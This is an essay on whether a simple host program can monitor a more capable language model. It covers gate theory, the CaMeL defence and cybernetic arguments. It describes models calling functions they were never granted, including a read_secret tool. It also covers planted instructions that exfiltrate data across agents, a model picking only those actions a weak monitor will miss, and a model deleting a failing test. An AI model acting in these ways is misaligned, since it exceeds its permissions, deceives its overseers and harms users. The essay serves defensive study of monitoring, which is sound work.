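# Can a host program monitor a language model without matching its capabilities?

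## What a host program sees and what monitoring means

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot by itself send an email, move money or delete a file. When a company offers a model as an "agent" that does such things, a second, much simpler program, called the host program, passes text to the model, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in it, and sends back the results. Programmers write the host program in ordinary code, and it can be short. The finished agent in *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a tutorial on the technology blog Educated Guesswork, has fewer than 350 lines of code.

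The model acts only through the host program, so the host program is the obvious place for a monitor. A monitor is any program, hand-written or learned, that reads what the model has done so far and judges it. The question is whether a monitor can do this while being much less capable than the model. Some people think a small fixed program is enough, because it only has to block forbidden actions and never has to understand the model. Others think the monitor must match the model, because a capable model can find harmful actions that look harmless to anything less capable. An intermediate view is that a weaker monitor can be enough if checking an action is easier than devising it, or if the monitor has information the model cannot hide.

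### The tool loop

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's Claude models, the model "never runs anything on its own". The procedure is much the same in OpenAI's *Function calling*:

1. The host program sends the model a body of text. It contains the user's request and a list of the available tools, each with a name, a description in plain words and the arguments it takes.
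2. The model replies, either with ordinary text for the user or with a tool call: a structured request that gives the tool's name, the arguments and an identifier. One reply can hold several calls.
3. The host program parses the call, looks for a function of that name in its own code, and runs it or refuses.
4. The host program adds the result, or an error message, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model.
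5. The model replies again, and the loop continues until a reply contains no tool call.

The host program has power only in step 3. OpenAI's sample code has one branch for a weather tool and one for a send_email tool, and it raises an error for any other name. The run can continue after a refusal. The reply format in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* includes a field that marks a result as an error, and the model can then try something else.

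The model depends on the host program for everything it receives about the outside world. In the Educated Guesswork tutorial, a read_temperature tool with no thermometer attached always returned 25, and the model told the user that it was 25°C. The tutorial's model also keeps no memory between requests. After the author mentioned his blue shirt, the model couldn't tell him its colour until he changed the host program to resend the whole conversation with each request. A host program of this kind therefore already holds a full copy of the visible conversation, and logging it takes almost no extra work.

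The exception is tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, including web search and code execution. The host program usually receives the call and its result together, after the tool has run. It can choose not to enable these tools, but it cannot stop an individual call.

### What the host program can observe

The trace is the sequence of actions and results that the host program has seen so far in one run. It includes the full arguments of each action, such as the address and body of an email or the recipient and amount of a payment. A host program that also controls the computer the tools run on can log which files change, which programs start and which network connections open. This logging matters most when the tool is a command line, because a single call can do almost anything.

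Whether the host program also receives the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts, depends on who runs the model. OpenAI has released its gpt-oss models for anyone to run, and its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass along their unedited reasoning. The companies reveal much less of the reasoning from models they host themselves. Anthropic returns at most a summary, written by a different model, and on newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 it omits even that unless the programmer asks for it. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought". The host program does receive an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which it cannot read but must return unchanged during tool use.

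OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy. The host program can request a summary of the reasoning, and it receives a count of the tokens (the word fragments in which a model processes text) used for reasoning. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning that the host program never received. A model's activations, the internal numerical states from which it computes its output, stay on the machine that runs the model, so only someone with access to that machine can attach an activation probe, a small classifier that tests for a given condition in those numbers.

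A log records a model's actions, but not their purpose or what they will lead to. A call to transfer money looks the same whether it pays an invoice or sends money to a fraudster. The host program can record that the model saved a script, but not what will happen when a colleague runs it next month. A monitor has to infer purpose and consequences from the trace, and the inference can be wrong.

### Four tasks under one word

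People use "monitoring" for at least four tasks. Recording means keeping the trace. Predicting means working out what the model will do next. Interpreting means working out why it did what it did. Enforcing means setting a limit on actions and stopping those that would cross it. These tasks require very different levels of ability, and evidence that a weak program can do one is not evidence that it can do another.

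Chess shows the difference between checking a move and predicting or explaining it. The code library python-chess generates the legal moves in a position, and one line of code tests whether a proposed move is among them. At the start of a game, it rejects a move from a8 to a1. A cheap laptop with this library can referee a champion chess engine for years without letting an illegal move through, and it can keep the score sheet too. But it cannot explain why the engine gave up a knight or predict the engine's next move. If it could predict the engine's moves, it could play as well as the engine by playing them.

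But the referee guarantees only that each move is legal, so it will always allow the move that checkmates you. This isn't a defect in chess, because nobody wants the referee to protect the losing side. A user who gives an assistant access to a bank account does want protection from losses, and enforcing the rules protects against only the losses those rules cover.

A gate is a monitor that can block an action before it takes effect. Security engineers call a gate a "reference monitor" only if every action must pass through it, the watched program cannot alter it, and it is small enough for people to verify.

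### An assistant with three rules

Shawn Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, follows an assistant that acts for a user through two tools, send_email and transfer. Three rules bind it:

- It may not email personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- Its transfers to any one recipient may not exceed a fixed cap in a day.
- Once the user revokes its access, it may send nothing further.

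To enforce the daily cap, the host program stores a running total for each recipient and each day. Before a transfer, it checks whether that total plus the new amount stays within the cap. Say the cap is £1,000 and the assistant has already sent one recipient £600 and then £300. A further £200 would bring the total to £1,100, so the gate refuses it and the total stays at £900. A later request for £100 goes through. The check works regardless of why the assistant wants to pay or how clever it is. It only needs correct inputs, which is why Ray has the day come from a trusted clock.

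Revocation needs even less, just a flag that starts as "no" and changes to "yes" when the user withdraws access. From then on, the gate blocks anything from being sent.

Only half of the rule on personal data can be checked with a lookup, which shows whether the recipient is on the list. The other half is whether a piece of text contains personal data, which is a semantic property because it depends on what the text means in its context. A pattern can find a card number or a phone number, but it will find nothing in "the man who runs the bakery on Mill Lane is back in hospital", which contains no name or digits but reveals a person's health to anyone local who knows the bakery. In Ray's terms, only a "fallible judge" can evaluate this condition, whether the judge is a person, a classifier or another language model.

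A gate could avoid the judgement by blocking all email to unapproved recipients. It would never let personal data through to them, but it would also block every harmless message to a new customer, and most users would soon switch it off.

### Counting a monitor's mistakes

So describing a monitor's accuracy takes two error rates. The miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and the false-block rate is the share of acceptable actions it stops. The counter and the flag can have zero for both rates if their inputs are correct. A learned monitor usually gives each action a suspicion score and blocks actions that score above a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the false-block rate but raises the miss rate.

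Researchers often summarize this trade-off with a single number, the AUC, which is the chance that the monitor scores a random violation as more suspicious than a random acceptable action, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two violations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three acceptable actions score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a violation with an acceptable action. The violation scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

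A monitor with an AUC of that size can still be impractical as a gate. Ray had 23 monitors score 132 short instructions, 97 ordinary user tasks and 35 attackers' goals. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, reached an AUC of 0.81. With its threshold set to miss at most a tenth of the attackers' goals, it missed about 1% of them and blocked 78% of the ordinary tasks. The instructions had no context, and 35 violations are few to set a threshold on, so these figures are a poor guide to how a gate would perform in real use. They do support Ray's request for the two error rates at the chosen threshold rather than the AUC alone.

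Even a low false-block rate can produce mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose that the assistant proposes 10,000 actions in a month and that 10 of them break the rule on personal data. The monitor has a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 1%. It stops 9 of the 10 violations. It also stops about 100 of the 9,990 acceptable actions. Of the 109 actions it blocks, then, only 9 are violations, or about one in twelve, and whoever reviews the blocks will spend most of the time apologising to users. In general, if q is the share of actions that are violations, m the miss rate and f the false-block rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

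q(1 − m) / [q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f].

If f were 0.1% instead of 1%, the monitor in the example would block about 10 acceptable actions, and roughly half of its blocks would be correct.

The chance of missing at least one violation also grows over a run. If a model attempts H violations and the monitor misses each independently with probability m, at least one gets through with probability 1 − (1 − m)^H. For ten attempts and a miss rate of 10%, that is 65%. Independence is a strong assumption, since a phrasing that gets past the monitor once will probably get past it again. But a sent email cannot be recalled, and a single miss is enough to breach the rule on personal data.

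### A check that someone left out

Some failures occur because the host program lacks a check, not because a check has a high error rate. The simplest check is whether the model may use the tool it has just called. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) describes a case where this check was missing. Piotr Czapla was working in Solveit, a programming environment in which users grant functions to a model one at a time, when Claude 4.5 called add_msg, a function he had not granted. The host program ran it, and a new note appeared on his screen. The program had given the model a list of only the granted tools, but it looked up the model's calls by name among all the functions in the environment.

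Czapla's libraries now have the missing check. To reproduce the fault, he switched the check off, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a single tool for reading web addresses, and defined a second function, read_secret, that the model was not allowed to call. He wrote in the chat that the model could use read_secret and told it to do so. The model made the call and the host program ran it. When he added an exclamation mark to the first message, the model declined, correctly saying that it had no such tool. When he kept the exclamation mark and changed the name of a code module in the same message, the model made the forbidden call again. He got similar behaviour from Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok with more contrived prompts. In another test, a Claude Sonnet model permitted only to list issues on GitHub, a site for sharing code, called a different function and retrieved his email address.

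Prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads that the model then follows as if it were an instruction from its user. Developers often try to limit the damage by giving a model that reads web pages no tool that can reach secrets. This defence fails if the host program will run any function the model names, including ones the model was not given.

The fix is one line of code that checks whether the name in the call is on the list of granted tools. Czapla thinks the companies should do this before a call reaches the host program, as OpenAI's default settings largely do by forcing calls into the format of the granted tools. Until they all do, he thinks whoever writes the host program should do it. He could hardly have predicted which of his prompts would produce the forbidden call, since an exclamation mark changed the outcome. The check works without such predictions, and it works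 equally well on a more capable model.

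## The case that a small fixed program is enough

People who think a small fixed program is enough want the host program to check a language model's actions the way a cash machine enforces a daily limit. The machine only has to compare two numbers, so the limit works equally well against a child and a professor of mathematics. Similarly, the host program has to apply its rule correctly, but it doesn't need to represent how the model chooses its actions. Security engineers have worked on this basis since the early 1970s, when the actions came from human programmers.

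### Guarding a computer against its own users

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's work on how to do this when one of the users might be hostile and could write and run any program. The panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The report gives three requirements for a reference monitor: every access goes through it, nobody can tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

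He used them to explain why a Honeywell computer of the time was insecure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But when a program needed to read from or write to a device, the operating system did so on its behalf, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, so some accesses escaped it. The operating system itself did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and people who tried to break into it had succeeded several times.

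The monitor must be small enough to analyse completely, because attacks alone can never show that a system is secure. Anderson noted that no known team hired to break into the computers of the day had failed. He argued that even if one had, the system's security would still have been unknown. A hand-written gate of a few dozen lines can meet this requirement, but nobody knows how to completely analyse the billions of weights in a monitor that is itself a language model.

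None of these requirements limits how clever the hostile programmer may be, but whoever builds the system must take care to meet them. The host program in Czapla's example failed the access requirement because it ran functions without any check beforehand. Anderson also thought that a secure system was much easier to build if its users could only query a database and couldn't write programs. An assistant with two narrow tools is like those users, while an agent with a command line is like the programmer.

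### Rules with a point of no return

Anderson's requirements leave open which rules a monitor can enforce. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers any monitor that watches a program step by step and stops it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor's decisions can depend only on the steps so far, not on what the program will do next or would have done with different input. The monitor therefore has to evaluate each run on its own and reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. It also can't allow a breach that later steps might correct, because the run might end before they happen.

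Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which he and Bowen Alpern had defined in the 1980s. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning, called a bad prefix, after which the run breaks the rule however it continues.

The assistant's £1,000 daily cap is an example. Once the assistant has paid one recipient £600, £300 and £200 in a day, it has exceeded the cap whatever it does afterwards, so the trace up to the third payment is a bad prefix. The trace up to the second payment is a good prefix, meaning that it contains no bad prefix.

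Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, so it stores only one bit. It allows everything until the program reads a file, and after that it allows everything except sending. Rules of this kind are easy to combine, because several monitors watching the same program enforce all their rules at once. A programmer can add a rule without rewriting the others.

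Defining what counts as sending is often the hard part, because a program may have many ways to send a message and the monitor must recognise all of them. Listing them takes a minute for an assistant whose only outlets are send_email and transfer, but it may take a long time for an agent that can run any command, and somebody will probably overlook one.

### The exact boundary for a gate

Ray gives a sharper result for the kind of gate a host program can run. He requires that the gate never let a violation through, whatever actions the model proposes, and never block or alter anything in a run that obeys the rule. The gate may query a fixed list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether a recipient is on the approved list, and Ray assumes that the answers are correct. For any rule that at least one run obeys, he proves (Theorem 1) that a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the rule is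 a safety property and the gate's machinery can recognise the good prefixes. That machinery is a finite set of states, a few stored values and some counters, such as a running total for each recipient.

One half of the proof shows how to build the gate. A program that recognises good prefixes runs alongside the model. When the model proposes an action, the gate works out which state the recogniser would enter. If that state is bad, the gate blocks the action and the recogniser stays in its current state. Otherwise the action goes ahead and the recogniser enters the new state. The completed actions therefore never form a bad prefix. If the model proposes a run that obeys the rule, every prefix of that run is good, so the gate blocks none of its actions.

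The other half shows that a gate can enforce no other rules. Suppose a gate meets both demands for a rule that is not a safety property. Then some run x breaks the rule, although every finite beginning of x also begins some run that satisfies it. Let the model propose the actions of x in order. At each step, the gate has the same history and proposal as in some run that satisfies the rule, where it may not block. A deterministic gate gives the same answer to the same input, so it allows every step of x, and the violation goes through. The good prefixes must also be recognisable, because we can test any finite trace by running it through the gate and rejecting it if the gate blocks anything.

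This half depends on what "letting a violation through" means. Ray's formal definition counts only runs that contain a bad prefix, and x contains none, so x doesn't count. The argument works if a gate counts as failing whenever the whole run breaks the rule, which is the natural reading and the one Ray himself relies on when he discusses payments that nobody confirms.

The half that builds the gate matters most for this view. It covers every possible sequence of proposals, so it applies whether they come from a simple script or from a model that outwits everyone who wrote the host program. The size of the gate depends on the rule. For the daily cap, the gate needs one lookup, one addition and one comparison per transfer, even if a company replaces the model with a much more capable one.

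All three of the assistant's rules are safety properties, including the rule on personal data, because nobody can recall a sent email. That rule is difficult because it needs a fallible judge. The theorem takes the judge's answer as given, so the gate's guarantee is only as reliable as that answer. Anyone who relies on the theorem therefore has to show that a simple program can look up the facts in the rule.

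People also need to check whether each rule can ever block anything, since a mistake in writing it can leave it with no effect. Ray shows that no algorithm can answer this for every rule in a language with two counters that can go up, go down and be compared with zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer, so the question is as hard as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. An algorithm can answer it if counters only go up, rules compare them only with fixed numbers, and each recipient's counters stay separate from everyone else's. The algorithm can then treat all totals above the cap as the same case and needs to examine only one recipient. The daily cap and the revocation rule both satisfy these restrictions.

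### Rules that no gate can enforce exactly

Ray's example of a rule outside the boundary is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An assistant that pays and then waits forever breaks this rule, but the breach never becomes final, because the confirmation could still arrive. The gate has to allow or block the payment when the model proposes it, so it risks either allowing a payment that is never confirmed or blocking one that would have been. A monitor that could hold the payment and release it on confirmation would solve the problem, but few suppliers will confirm a payment before they receive it.

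A programmer can settle for a different rule that a gate can enforce, for example that the assistant may not make a second payment while the first is unconfirmed. This takes a single flag and limits the loss to one unconfirmed payment. A gate cannot enforce a deadline, such as "every payment is confirmed within 24 hours", because it cannot stop the clock. Such a rule is still a safety property, since the breach is final when the time runs out. Schneider uses a similar rule, that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a shared resource, to show that monitors cannot enforce every safety property. Basin et al. (2012) also point out that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Ray's theorem avoids this difficulty because he assumes that the gate can block every action in the trace, which excludes the passing of time.

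Rules about leaks are harder still to enforce. Suppose that the assistant can read its user's medical appointments and replies to an invitation with "Tuesday doesn't suit". The reply reveals something about the appointments only if the assistant would have written something else had they been different. A monitor cannot determine this from the trace, which contains only the run that happened. Schneider concludes that no monitor can exactly enforce a rule against information flow. He and Michael Clarkson later called rules about sets of runs "hyperproperties".

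Monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule that also blocks some harmless behaviour. The ban on sending after reading a file is such a rule. If all messages go through the monitor, no message can carry the file's contents, but the assistant also can't reply to an email once it has opened the attachment. Blocking everything would prevent leaks too, so the view that a small program is enough is attractive in practice only if other rules can prevent leaks while blocking much less harmless behaviour.

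### Keeping planted text out of the plan

One such substitute follows individual pieces of data through the run. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues used it in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection from Google DeepMind that they described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose that a user asks an assistant to summarize some meeting notes and email the summary to Priya, and that an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the assistant to send them to an outside address as well. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design, the run goes like this:

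1. A planning model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarized and emails the result to Priya.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs this program. It stores the notes as a value that the planning model never reads.
3. Another model, which has no tools, reads the notes and writes the summary.
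4. The interpreter keeps a label on each value that records where it came from and who may read it. The summary inherits the labels of the notes.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with a set of rules. It might check, for example, whether Priya may read material from that folder.

The attacker's line may spoil the summary, but it cannot add a second email, because the planning model finished the program before any model read the notes. The labels deal with attacks on the arguments of a call, such as an altered address. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that if the address comes from the notes, the rules can forbid the interpreter from sending private data there. The interpreter never has to decide whether a sentence is an attack, a judgement that a clever attacker could exploit.

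This protection has limits. If the plan contains a choice, such as emailing Priya if the notes mention a deadline and Tom if they don't, planted text can still determine who gets the email. CaMeL also depends on the planning model being trustworthy. A model with harmful aims of its own could write a harmful plan, and only the rules at the tool calls could then block it.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, the collection of tasks and attacks from which Ray took his 132 instructions. They agree that it stops almost every attack but disagree about how well it performs ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes its task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected system. *SecureClaw* (2026), whose developers built a competing defence and ran CaMeL through an adapter, reports a much worse result. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only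 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for the competing defence. In the tests for *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL was also much slower than simple filters, partly because the planning model must write a whole program.

How the tools were prepared probably explains some of the disagreement. The planning model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues added a full description of the output to every tool before their tests, and they report that the original evaluation of CaMeL needed these descriptions too.

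The drop in completed tasks also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but if it holds, it helps the case for a small program, because the same interpreter would reduce task completion less as models become more capable.

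Their main finding is a gap in the protection. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send Julie a summary of some job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside email address. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both followed their plans. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole text as a trusted request, so its plan included an email to the attacker.

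This kind of attack was rare in their larger test, which had 949 attacked tasks for each of the five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded when each agent had its own copy of CaMeL. Every success against CaMeL used the gap between agents. The researchers closed it by giving agents a separate channel for data and having the interpreter refuse any instruction to another agent that depends on a tool's output. No attack then succeeded. They had set no rules at the tool calls, so these figures measure only how well CaMeL protects the plan. The repair worked without a smarter monitor by keeping the labels on data passed between agents, much as Anderson required every access to go through the check.

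Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, favours this approach. He proposed separating the model that has tools from the model that reads untrusted text, an idea Debenedetti and colleagues later built on in CaMeL. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, he praises their design because it "doesn't just throw more AI at the problem". On his weblog he also welcomed a 2025 paper by Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues on ways to design safer agents. Those designs prevent an agent from carrying out arbitrary tasks, so their supporters accept a less useful agent in return for more security. Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, called CaMeL "an important advance" in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025), published on Schneier on Security.

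### A simple controller behind a complex one

Control engineers have a similar way of using programs they cannot verify. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, a complex controller normally runs a machine while a simple, verified controller stands by. A switch monitors the machine's state and hands control to the simple controller before the machine leaves the range of states from which that controller can recover. The complex controller may be better in almost every respect, and nobody has to prove anything about it. In 2018, Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied a related idea to learned controllers, using a "shield" that checks the actions a controller chooses and corrects the unsafe ones. Ray regards his gate as a descendant of these shields.

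Simplex needs a model of the machine, because the switch has to determine which states the simple controller can recover from. It also needs a safe state to return to. According to Ray, shields similarly require a test that distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones without error, and a simplified model of the surroundings with a finite number of states.

Unlike an aircraft, an office assistant can usually just stop. In Ray's framework, a blocked action has no effect on the outside world, so blocking can never create a bad prefix, and the gate always has a safe option. But Theorem 1 leaves out the delay a block causes and the model's response to it. Ray analyses the response separately, because a model may react to a block by proposing a new violation, which a fallible judge could miss. Stopping can also do harm that the rule doesn't cover. For example, if a gate blocks the last step of moving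 a customer database, the company may be left with two incomplete copies.

The gate needs a model of the world to enforce some rules but not others. It can enforce a cap on transfers without knowing anything about the recipients, because the cap limits only the assistant's own actions. A rule against emails that lead customers to lose money depends on what happens after the emails are sent. To enforce that rule as Simplex would, the gate would have to predict how customers will react, and engineers have no model of customers as good as their models of aircraft.

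## The case that the monitor must match the model

The language model that writes a company's emails draws on knowledge of customers, money and persuasion, and a gate would need much of the same knowledge to judge those emails. People who think the monitor must match the model start from cases like this. They accept that a few lines of code can enforce a daily cap, but they expect a capable model to do most of its harm without breaking any such rule, and they doubt that a monitor can judge what it doesn't understand. Their arguments come from programming practice, cybernetics, reasoning about agents smarter than oneself, and the theory of computation. These arguments vary widely in strength, and those from the theory of computation count against strong monitors as well as weak ones.

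### From ten file operations to a command line

Suppose the host program gives the model a tool with ten operations for handling files in one project folder: list, read, create, append, copy, move, rename, delete, make a folder, and show a file's size. A programmer can write a monitor for this tool in an afternoon. For every call, the monitor works out the full path of each file, follows any links, and refuses the call if a path leads outside the folder. Another rule might let the model delete only files it created in the same run, which requires the monitor to keep a list of those files. A tester can go through every kind of call because there are only ten operations and two rules.

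Then the company replaces the tool with a command line, and the request changes from "rename these files" to "get the tests passing before Friday's release". The model proposes deleting a test. If the team dropped the feature that the test covers, deleting it is routine cleanup. If the feature is still there and broken, deleting the test hides the fault until customers find it. The command is identical in both cases, so to tell them apart the monitor has to know what tests are for, read the code and find out what the team decided. The model's next command may copy a database to another server, and the monitor would need different knowledge to judge whether that is a backup or a theft.

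The argument from such cases has four steps:

1. When an agent has general tools and open-ended goals, the same action can be harmless or harmful, so a monitor has to interpret it.
2. Interpreting it takes broad knowledge of the situation.
3. People cannot write this knowledge down as rules, which is why they trained a network to acquire it.
4. The monitor therefore has to be a trained network that knows about as much as the model does.

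The third step has a long history. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that we know more than we can tell. Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, for example, but can't explain how they do it. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit growing computing power are the most effective by a large margin. He also called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advised researchers to build in only the methods a system needs to discover that complexity. A programmer who adds a rule to a monitor for each new kind of command is going against this advice.

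The first three steps are plausible for an agent with a command line, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. They support using a monitor that has learned from data, and a learned monitor can be much smaller than the model it watches. Experiments are needed to find out how much smaller it can be without missing too much.

A simple monitor can still check some things even if it cannot interpret everything. On the machine with the command line, the host program can cut off the network, make the customer database read-only, and save a copy of every file before the model changes it. None of this requires interpreting what a test is for. The model can still delete the wrong test, but it cannot send the database anywhere, and the team can restore the test once somebody notices. Sutton's lesson doesn't count against such limits, because it is about how to make a system good at a task, and a ban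 on network connections contains no theory of the world that a learned system could improve on.

A hand-written monitor still works when the tools become more general, but it covers a smaller share of what can go wrong. Tightening it to cover more soon blocks legitimate work, since most releases need the network at some point.

### Counting responses

Cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, offers an apparent proof that a controller must be as complex as the thing it controls. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the field's founders, called this principle the law of requisite variety, where "variety" means the number of different states something can be in.

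If a regulator faces 100 possible disturbances and has 5 possible responses, it must use at least one response for 20 or more disturbances. Ashby assumes that the same response to two different disturbances produces two different outcomes, so the regulator cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 20. It would need 100 responses to hold everything to a single outcome.

Engineers usually measure variety in bits, the logarithm to base 2 of the number of states, so that the division becomes a subtraction. The disturbances have about 6.6 bits of variety and the responses about 2.3, which leaves at least 4.3 bits in the outcomes. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, gives the general form as

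V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K,

where D stands for the disturbances, R for the regulator's responses and E for the outcomes that matter. K is buffering, the variety that disappears without any active response.

In the law's terms, the model's possible actions are the disturbances and the monitor is the regulator. A more capable model can act in more ways. The law seems to imply that unless the monitor's range of responses grows too, more outcomes will escape the monitor's control.

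But a gate breaks Ashby's assumption because it can refuse. Whatever the model proposed, the immediate outcome of a refusal is always that nothing happens. Suppose 30 of the model's 100 possible actions are harmful. A gate with only two responses, allow and refuse, can let the other 70 through and turn the 30 into a single harmless outcome. It could even refuse all 100, which would take only one response and leave only one outcome.

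The people who developed the law knew about such cases. Ashby discussed the tortoise's shell, which reduces a great variety of bites and blows to almost no disturbance of the animal inside. Principia Cybernetica warns that a popular version of the law, in which the controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, "does not hold in general" because it leaves out buffering. Its example is a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions: speeding up or slowing down its random movements.

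The law also concerns only how many responses a regulator has, not how hard it is to choose between them. A gate that allows or refuses payments has two responses, whether the choice takes one comparison with a cap or an expert's knowledge of tax law. So the law sets no minimum on a gate's capability. It would matter more for a monitor that had to correct the model's work, because different errors need different corrections, while a gate can refuse all faulty work in the same way.

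### What a good regulator has to contain

Ashby also co-wrote a paper whose title makes a stronger claim, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970). The title suggests that if a monitor regulates a language model, the monitor must contain a model of that language model. An accurate model of something so capable would presumably be very capable itself.

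The paper's theorem is much weaker than its title. The state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state.

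To prove this, suppose that in some state an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to outcome B. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two outcomes is already more common overall, so it wasn't optimal. All the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Using several of them adds nothing, so the simplest optimal regulator uses only one.

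The response is then a function of the state, which is all "model" means in the theorem. A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19°C and off above it counts as a model of the room, although it contains no information about the walls or windows. Conant and Ashby also noted that other regulators, which they called "unnecessarily complex", may do equally well without being models. The paper's title omits this qualification.

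Wentworth (2021), in the blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls the paper's title and summary possibly the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He objects that the proof gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the system's state, and that even a regulator that just copies its input to its output would count as a model. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) acknowledges the paper's influence but considers its premises highly unlikely to hold in real settings, and sees no immediate use for the theorem in studying neural networks.

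Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) tried to rescue the idea in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting states, the agent and its surroundings stay within a chosen set of good states forever. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them as inputs arrive. But these beliefs can be trivial, and they depend partly on how the observer describes the agent.

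Such a belief may contain very little. For example, when the gate that enforces the daily cap has a stored total of £900, an observer can credit it with the belief that the assistant has paid £900 so far today. That belief is compatible with anything going on inside the language model. In the sense of Virgo and colleagues, the gate has a model of the payments, not of the language model.

Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator does need a substantial internal model. The regulator must make the best possible decisions while storing as little information as it can. It receives information in stages, and it must store what it will need later before new information determines which of a wide range of tasks it has to perform. Under these conditions, what it stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the system's state, given all the information it has received.

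A gate with one fixed rule doesn't meet the last condition, because its programmer knows from the start that only the running total will matter. A monitor that must be ready to judge any kind of action comes much closer to meeting it, so this version of the theorem gives some support to the claim that a general-purpose monitor needs a rich picture of the situation. But the theorem applies to a regulator that makes the best possible decisions, and a monitor can be useful even if it makes some mistakes.

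### Predicting a cleverer agent

The next argument is named after Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer. Vinge once tried to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author cannot work out what a much cleverer character would think of without being that clever too.

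*Vingean uncertainty*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, argues that, as with the chess engine, anyone who could predict a more capable AI agent's every action could perform just as well as the agent. A less capable monitor therefore cannot predict everything the model will do. If keeping the model safe requires knowing what it will do, the monitor has to be as capable as the model.

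The unpredictability also affects how a monitor should react to surprises. Arbital compares Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, with an imaginary player that picks each move at random, with the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. Your predictions for the two players are therefore identical. But if Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something you missed, whereas the random player has probably blundered. Similarly, a baffling command from a weak model is most likely a mistake, but a monitor has less reason to assume that about one from a far more capable model.

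A capable model may also be able to predict a weaker monitor, even though the monitor cannot predict the model. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of the ways to carry out some theft, and the model can work out in advance how the monitor will judge each one. The model can think of 100 ways and propose only one that it expects to pass. If the monitor's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 would pass is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With 300 ways, it is about 95%. The rejected ideas never reach the monitor, so nobody receives a warning. A miss rate measured on ordinary violations would be a poor guide to the risk from such a model.

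How well one agent predicts another doesn't reliably show which is more capable. The blog post *more on predicting agents* points out that nothing is harder to predict than a true random number generator, which isn't intelligent at all. It also describes two people, one who favours teamwork and one who favours independence. Each can predict what the other will do but sticks to their own approach because they think it is better, so the better predictor may still get worse results. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that an agent can be unpredictable because it considers options that people find hard to handle, even if it is less competent than they are overall. A model with unfamiliar habits could surprise a more capable monitor in this way.

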